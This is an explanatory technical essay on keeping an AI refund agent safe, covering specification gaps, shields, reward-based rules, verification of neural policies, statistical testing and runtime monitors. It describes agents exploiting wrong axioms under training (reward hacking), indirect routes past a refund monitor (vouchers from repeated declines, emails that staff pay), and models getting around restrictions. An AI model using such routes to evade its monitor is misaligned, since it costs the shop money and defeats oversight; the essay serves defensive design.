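The shop also has a loyalty system that automatically sends customers a 20-dollar apology voucher whenever the agent declines their request. The specification always permits `decline`, and its axioms don't mention the loyalty system. The customer with order 17 makes ten requests, and the agent declines them all. The customer now has 200 dollars in vouchers, but the monitor's total is still 0 and no manager has approved anything.

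The agent's log contains ten refusals, which look odd but are permitted, and the vouchers appear only in the loyalty system's ledger. Permitted calls can also cause harm through people's actions. If the accounts staff receive copies of the agent's emails and pay whatever those emails promise, the agent can cause a payment without calling `refund`.

A developer can find such paths by starting from the systems and people that can pay a customer and working back to whatever triggers each payment. Starting from the agent's tools is less reliable because a tool's description may omit its downstream effects. The loyalty system could then send its payments through the monitor, which would check them against the same total.

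A weaker repair is to report the vouchers to the monitor as uncontrollable actions. This keeps the total accurate, but the monitor can't stop a voucher once the agent has declined the request, so it would have to block `decline(17)` whenever another 20 dollars would break a rule. The agent might then be unable either to pay or to refuse, so changing the loyalty system is better.

### Why training finds rare errors

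Suppose the axioms are wrong for one *state-call pair* in a thousand. A state-call pair is a state of the shop and a call the agent could make in it, such as a second `decline` on the same order. An agent that picked pairs at random would have about a 2 per cent chance of hitting at least one wrong pair in 20 calls.

A learned policy doesn't pick at random. Suppose the shop trains its agent on customers' ratings, and customers give higher ratings when they receive money. Training makes highly rated calls more frequent, including those that pay out only because the axioms are wrong. The odds of choosing a wrong pair start at 1 to 999. If each round of training doubles them, they reach 1,024 to 999 after ten rounds:

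| Rounds of training | Calls that hit a wrong pair | Chance of at least one in 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 47% |
| 10 | 51% | over 99.9% |

The doubling is only an illustration, and real training may be faster or slower. Either way, the agent only has to repeat what earned good ratings. It doesn't need to know the rules or intend to get around them.

Choosing among finished agents has a similar effect. Suppose the shop tries 100 versions of its prompt, and each has a 1 per cent chance of producing an agent that often hits a wrong pair. The chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If the error raises ratings, the shop is likely to choose a version that makes it.

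Training favours exploiting errors that permit something the reward measures, such as extra payments. If an axiom wrongly blocks a call, the agent gains nothing by requesting it, and the shop sees the error as tasks that fail because the call was blocked.

This makes error rates measured in advance unreliable. In this example, ten rounds of training would raise the error rate ε in the earlier bound, n × ε, from 0.1 per cent to about 51 per cent, which makes the bound useless. Random tests of the axioms are still worth running. Testing 3,000 random pairs gives a developer a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong pair, but the agent can still find any that the tests missed. The developer therefore also has to check the calls that the trained agent makes.

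Trained models sometimes get around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action by Claude, some of them on real websites, with minimal real-world impact.

### Is one layer of checks enough?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe. They divide safety into three parts, each of which depends on information that becomes available at a different time.

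One example is a robot in a care home that has to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. Software can check that the plan fits the user's request and the home's rules before the robot observes anything. It needs current observations to find out that room 15 is closed for a medical procedure, and it can detect that a resident has stepped in front of the robot only while the robot is moving.

Bensalem and colleagues argue from three requirements. A system must check the request and the rules before it takes any action, because many actions can't be undone. It can check the surroundings only after observing them, and the movement only once it has begun. They conclude that a design with fewer than three separately certified stages either fails one of these requirements or contains all three stages inside a single component.

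Each of the three layers can also be measured separately. If each works with probability 0.99, the whole system is safe with probability at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97, even if the layers' failures aren't independent.

The core of the argument is sound, since no check can use a fact that doesn't exist yet. A monitor that approved a whole refund plan in the morning wouldn't notice if a manager revoked an approval at noon. But the argument still allows a single monitor that checks in several stages, such as the refund monitor, which checks every call against current values. Bensalem and colleagues would regard such a monitor as several layers with hidden boundaries, and would still object that an auditor can't measure the stages separately. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the monitor is unsafe.

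The three-part division also suits robots better than shop refunds. Bensalem and colleagues place compliance with the rules before any observation, but the 100-dollar rule depends on the current total and approval. The monitor can look up both and check everything together before it pays. Bensalem and colleagues object to combining these two stages because the agent may already have started to act, but looking up a database record doesn't pay out any money. A refund made as a single database update has no equivalent of the robot's movement, although the update can include a final check that the approval is still in force.

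They also argue that a check that doesn't observe the world must either assume the world's state or block nearly everything. The refund monitor is a counterexample, since it can still allow a first refund of 60 dollars on order 17 while the approvals database is down.

Adding a layer closes a gap in the specification only if that layer has information the others lack. If all three layers rely on the agent's report for `Consented(17)`, they all make the same mistake. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that layers built on the same language model can fail together. Comparing the agent's log with the payment and loyalty ledgers is more useful, because the ledgers don't depend on what the agent or the monitor recorded. The comparison would find both the repeated payout and the ten vouchers, but only after the money had gone.

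The 0.97 figure also depends on probabilities measured on a particular agent. Bensalem and colleagues say developers must remeasure them whenever the model changes. If training has steered the agent towards the errors in one layer, that layer's new figure could be far below 0.99.

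## Training and verifying the learned policy itself

The monitor's guarantee holds whatever policy the agent has learned. But the policy determines how often the monitor refuses a call, whether the agent finishes its tasks, and what it writes in its emails. A shop therefore has reasons to train the policy well and find out what it tends to do.

### Recognising a risk and avoiding it

Models that can explain why an action is dangerous often take it anyway. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this with 328 cases from the ToolEmu benchmark of simulated tools. Each case came from a recorded run in which an agent had done something risky. They put the cases to nine models in three ways:

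| Test | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Say whether the action is risky, given a short description | over 98% |
| Say whether the run is risky, given the full record | 60.3% to 88.4% |
| Continue the run from just before the risky action, without causing risk | 4.8% to 25.6% |

The bottom row covers only cases in which agents had already gone wrong, so it doesn't estimate how often agents behave safely in general. The upper two rows may overstate the models' ability, because every case was risky and a model that always answered "yes" would score 100 per cent on both.

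The gap between recognising risks and avoiding them was no smaller in more capable models, but adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on the bottom test from 9.1 to 53.6 per cent. The score reached 72.3 per cent when a second copy of the model, given a short description of the situation, criticised each proposed action.

All nine models are now old. In Soteria's tests, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 still broke a rule in most of the Toolathlon tasks it completed without a guard. Those tasks and rules differ from the earlier ones, so the results don't show whether the gap has narrowed, but it clearly hasn't closed.

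### Shields

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training makes it choose the ones that earn rewards more often. A *shield* removes unsafe actions from the agent's options. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a simple form that sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one. If no safe action is left, the agent takes a default action.

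Say the agent has refunded 100 dollars on order 17 without approval, and the shield uses the refund axioms:

| Next call | Probability without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| `refund(17,50)` | 0.5 | 0 |
| `send_email(17,x)` | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| `decline(17)` | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A monitor that refuses the refund gives the same result as the shield if the agent then chooses again with the same probabilities. Both give the same guarantee under the same assumptions. The shield adds protection during training, when the agent tries actions that a trained agent would rarely take.

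*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without a shield in a simulated world where an agent can slip into lava. Agents trained with a shield had few accidents. An agent without one learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training, so a good task score does not prove that an agent is safe.

### When the shield's model is learned

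The refund axioms give the new total exactly, but some risks depend on unknown probabilities, such as the chance that a customer is paid twice when the agent resends a refund that timed out. The shop can estimate this chance from its records. If 5 of 1,000 resent refunds led to double payments, the estimate is 0.5 per cent. If the shop accepts a risk of up to 1 per cent, a shield that uses this estimate lets the agent resend.

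With so few double payments, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield that assumes the worst rate in the range, so it would not let the agent always resend. If the shop later has 50 double payments in 10,000 cases, the range narrows to about 0.4 to 0.7 per cent, and the shield would let the agent always resend.

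The shield keeps a *violation budget*, the probability of a violation that the shop will still accept in the rest of the run. The agent may choose among its actions at random, as long as the worst-case risk of that choice stays within the budget. If the budget is 1 per cent and resending has a worst-case risk of 1.2 per cent, the agent could resend half the time and otherwise call a person, for a risk of 0.6 per cent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for a model with such ranges, their shield allows exactly the safe policies.

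In the real shop, the guarantee involves two probabilities. For example, the developer might be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a violation is at most 1 per cent. That confidence holds only if the records come from the system the agent now uses, so it lapses if the payment processor changes its software. In the experiments, agents sometimes exceeded the safety limit when their shields used single estimates, but stayed within it when the shields used ranges. The agents with range-based shields also earned more as the data grew.

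*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) handles worlds that are too complex for a table of probabilities. A neural network learns to predict what happens next, and before each action the shield uses the network to sample imagined runs. If the developer wants a 99 per cent chance of safety and allows for an error of half a percentage point, at least 99.5 per cent of the imagined runs must be safe. The developer has to supply the size of the error, and if the network's predictions are worse than that, the shield can approve an action that is too risky.

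### After the shield is gone

An agent trained with a shield may behave badly without it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports tests on a game in which two snakes compete for apples. After 270,000 training games, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. All the agents did about equally well with the shield on, but when it was off, the agent trained without a shield did better than all those trained with one. A penalty of 100 points for every blocked action during training didn't remove the difference.

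A refund agent could pick up the same habit. If the monitor always refuses `refund(17,500)` and the refusal carries little penalty for the agent, training may do little to make that request rarer. This does no harm until somebody connects the agent to a new payment tool without a monitor. A shop should therefore retest the agent before removing the monitor or adding a tool that bypasses it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also found that agents had relied too much on the shield when it was suddenly switched off. It proposes instead applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent takes some unsafe actions and learns from the bad results. This gives up the shield's guarantee while the agent is still learning, so a shop should do it only with simulated customers and payments.

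### Rewards for keeping the rules

Shields can't make an agent write to the customer after a refund, but rewards can encourage it. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) defines a *restraining bolt* as a set of temporal rules, each with a reward that the agent earns when its run satisfies the rule.

For the rule that an email must follow every refund, software needs to track only whether an email is due. A refund sets this value to "yes" and an email sets it back to "no". The bolt could give 5 points if the run ends with no email due. The agent receives the value as an extra input because it might otherwise be unable to tell whether an email is due. With this input, the reward no longer depends on the rest of the history, so standard learning algorithms apply. De Giacomo and colleagues show that the best policy for this extended problem is also best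 for the original one.

The bolt can use facts that the agent doesn't observe. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It can observe where the people and trays are, but not how old anyone is or what they have already had. The bolt has those facts and rewards the robot for serving each person exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. Nobody has to write axioms connecting the robot's inputs to the bolt's.

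The policy with the highest total reward may break the rules. If skipping the email lets the agent handle another request worth 8 points, it gains more than the 5-point bonus it loses. A bonus of 50 points would fix that, but to set it the developer has to know roughly how large the agent's other rewards are. Training may also fail to find the highest-reward policy. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore promise conformance only "as much as possible". That is good enough for encouraging emails, but the monitor should still enforce the limits on refunds.

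### Proofs about a neural policy

A developer can also try to prove that a trained network never leads to a bad state. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced policy predicate abstraction, which checks a network against a model of its actions. Each action has a guard (its precondition) and an update (a description of its effects). The network selects one action in each state.

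A small network handles order 17 with no monitor. It can either refund 50 dollars or close the case, and the payment system accepts any refund. The network refunds whenever the total refunded is below 200 dollars and, because of a fault, also when it is between 260 and 280 dollars. If the total starts at 0, can it ever exceed 300 dollars?

The method sorts the states into groups and asks a solver which groups the network can move between:

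1. It starts with two groups, totals up to 300 and totals above 300. The solver finds a move from one to the other, since the network refunds at 270 and the total becomes 320.
2. This isn't yet a violation, because the run starts at 0, and a refund from there leads only to 50. The groups are too coarse.
3. The method works backwards through the refund. A total above 300 afterwards requires a total above 250 beforehand, so it splits the lower group at 250.
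4. The solver now looks for a move out of the group of totals up to 250. There is none, because the network refunds only below 200, which leads to 249 at most. The total therefore never exceeds 300.

Step 3 is the same operation as regression. The fault at 260 remains, but the proof shows that no run starting from 0 reaches it. This couldn't be proved from the action model alone, because the model allows a refund at any total.

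In the 2022 version, people supplied the dividing lines between groups. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) describes software that finds them. Sometimes a suspected path fails because the network takes the required action in one state of a group but not in the state that the run reaches. The software then adds a line between those two states. Each question to the solver involves only one decision by the network, so it takes much less computation to answer than a question about a sequence of decisions.

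The tests covered 27 networks on moving blocks, sliding tiles and delivering packages. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. With a 12-hour limit per network, the software proved 14 safe, found a real violation in 6 and left 7 undecided. A general-purpose verification tool proved none of them safe, although it was sometimes quicker at finding violations. Proof time rose steeply with network size. For one task with four blocks, the proof took about 6 minutes with 16 neurons per layer, 10 minutes with 32 and 7 hours with 64.

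*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) allows actions to have random effects and computes bounds on the probability of a violation. The software finished 16 of 32 analyses. For one network, it put the worst-case probability between 17 and 19 per cent. In 10 of the 16 finished cases, the worst-case probability was at least 95 per cent, so the method was more often useful for exposing bad policies than for certifying good ones. For several unfinished cases, it established only that the probability was between 10 and 100 per cent.

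These methods assume that the network always makes the same choice in the same state, but language models usually choose partly at random. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verify small networks that choose at random. For each group of states, they compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of each action, then use these to derive an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

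A proof about the network can cover duties that a monitor can't enforce without banning refunds, such as "an email follows every refund within five calls." If the model includes a counter for the calls since the refund, this duty can be verified by checking whether the system can reach a state where five calls have passed without an email. For the price limit, the monitor already gives a guarantee with far less effort.

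### The distance to language models

The largest networks in those two studies by Vinzent and his co-authors have 128 hidden neurons, while a language model has billions of parameters. Checking a proposed invariant is easier than finding the groups from scratch, but even that has been shown only for networks with about a thousand neurons in each of two layers.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks on a single decision from checks on whole runs. Tools for single decisions are more mature, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. The survey compares these tools on networks for tasks such as avoiding aircraft collisions, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Another obstacle, according to the survey, is that there are no standard benchmarks for checks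 on whole runs.

Many of these tools rely on networks that compute piecewise-linear functions, which solvers handle well. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, aren't piecewise linear. They also base each decision on a history of varying length, so a proof must cover every history that could occur. Marzari and colleagues call this an open problem.

For a refund agent, those histories include every message that a customer might write. The developer would have to describe them all in the action model and would need the network's weights, which companies with closed models don't release. The proof would have to be redone whenever the weights changed. Nobody is close to proving that a language model will never request `refund(17,500)`.

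### What clean test runs establish

Testing works for a network of any size. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes *statistical model checking*, in which a developer runs the policy many times in a model of its environment and estimates how often it breaks a rule. The developer needs only the policy's choices, not its weights.

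Suppose the shop's agent completes 3,000 independent test runs with no violation. If the true violation rate per run is p, the chance of such a clean result is:

```
(1 − p)^3000
```

If the true violation rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no violations in 3,000 runs would be about 5 per cent, and at higher rates it would be smaller. After 3,000 clean runs, the developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. With one violation in the 3,000 runs, the limit rises to about 0.16 per cent, and with three, to 0.26 per cent. Even with a limit of 0.1 per cent, a shop with 10,000 orders could expect up to ten violations. Lowering the limit to 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 clean runs.

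This limit holds only if the runs are independent. If the 3,000 runs are 100 repeats of 30 tasks, and the agent behaves almost the same way each time, the shop has in effect tested 30 cases. Thirty clean cases lower the limit only to about 9.5 per cent.

The test tasks must also resemble the real ones. If a certain phrase always makes the agent promise an unapproved refund, and one customer in 10,000 uses it, the test has only a 26 per cent chance of including it. If the phrase then spreads online and one customer in 100 tries it, the violation rate rises to 1 per cent, ten times the limit that the test seemed to establish. Training the agent further or changing its prompt also makes the old result obsolete.

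Someone has to judge whether each run contained a violation. If the judge misses a quarter of violations, 3,000 apparently clean runs give an upper limit on the violation rate of 0.13 per cent instead of 0.1. This testing is most useful for harm that the monitor can't block, such as false promises in emails, and for counting how often the agent requests forbidden calls.

### Predicting violations during a run

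Recorded runs can also help monitor an agent while it works. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses them to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A developer chooses a few yes-or-no facts to describe the state, and software counts how often each state follows another. During a run, a monitor computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

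Such a chain could estimate the chance that an agent sends the email that should follow a refund. Suppose that in past runs, an agent that owed an email sent it next in 90 per cent of cases, looked something up in 8 per cent and stopped in 2 per cent. After a lookup it still owes the email, so the chance that the run ends without one is 0.02 / (1 − 0.08), or about 2.2 per cent. If the shop wants at least a 98 per cent chance of an email, the monitor would remind the agent as soon as the refund goes out.

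Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot that GPT-4o-mini controlled. The monitor could either stop the robot or add a warning to its prompt:

| Response to a predicted violation | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strict threshold, stopping the robot prevented most unsafe runs but lowered the task completion rate by 49 percentage points. Warning the robot lowered it by only 12 points and still prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models often avoid a risk once it is pointed out.

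ProbGuard also monitored a simulated self-driving car, which doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, it predicted violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms on the safe runs tested. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so the longer warning doesn't show that it predicted violations better.

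Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs, although they calculated that an estimate within 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence needs at least 185 runs for the car and 530 for the robot. More runs would not fix a chain whose states leave out something important. For example, an agent may be much more likely to stop without sending the email when the customer is angry, and a chain whose states don't include the customer's mood can't represent this difference.

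The chain also describes the agent as it was when the runs were recorded, so the shop has to rebuild it whenever the model or prompt changes. If the shop uses the chain only for reminders and leaves blocking to the monitor, a bad prediction may cause a needless reminder or a missed email, but it can't let an unapproved refund through.
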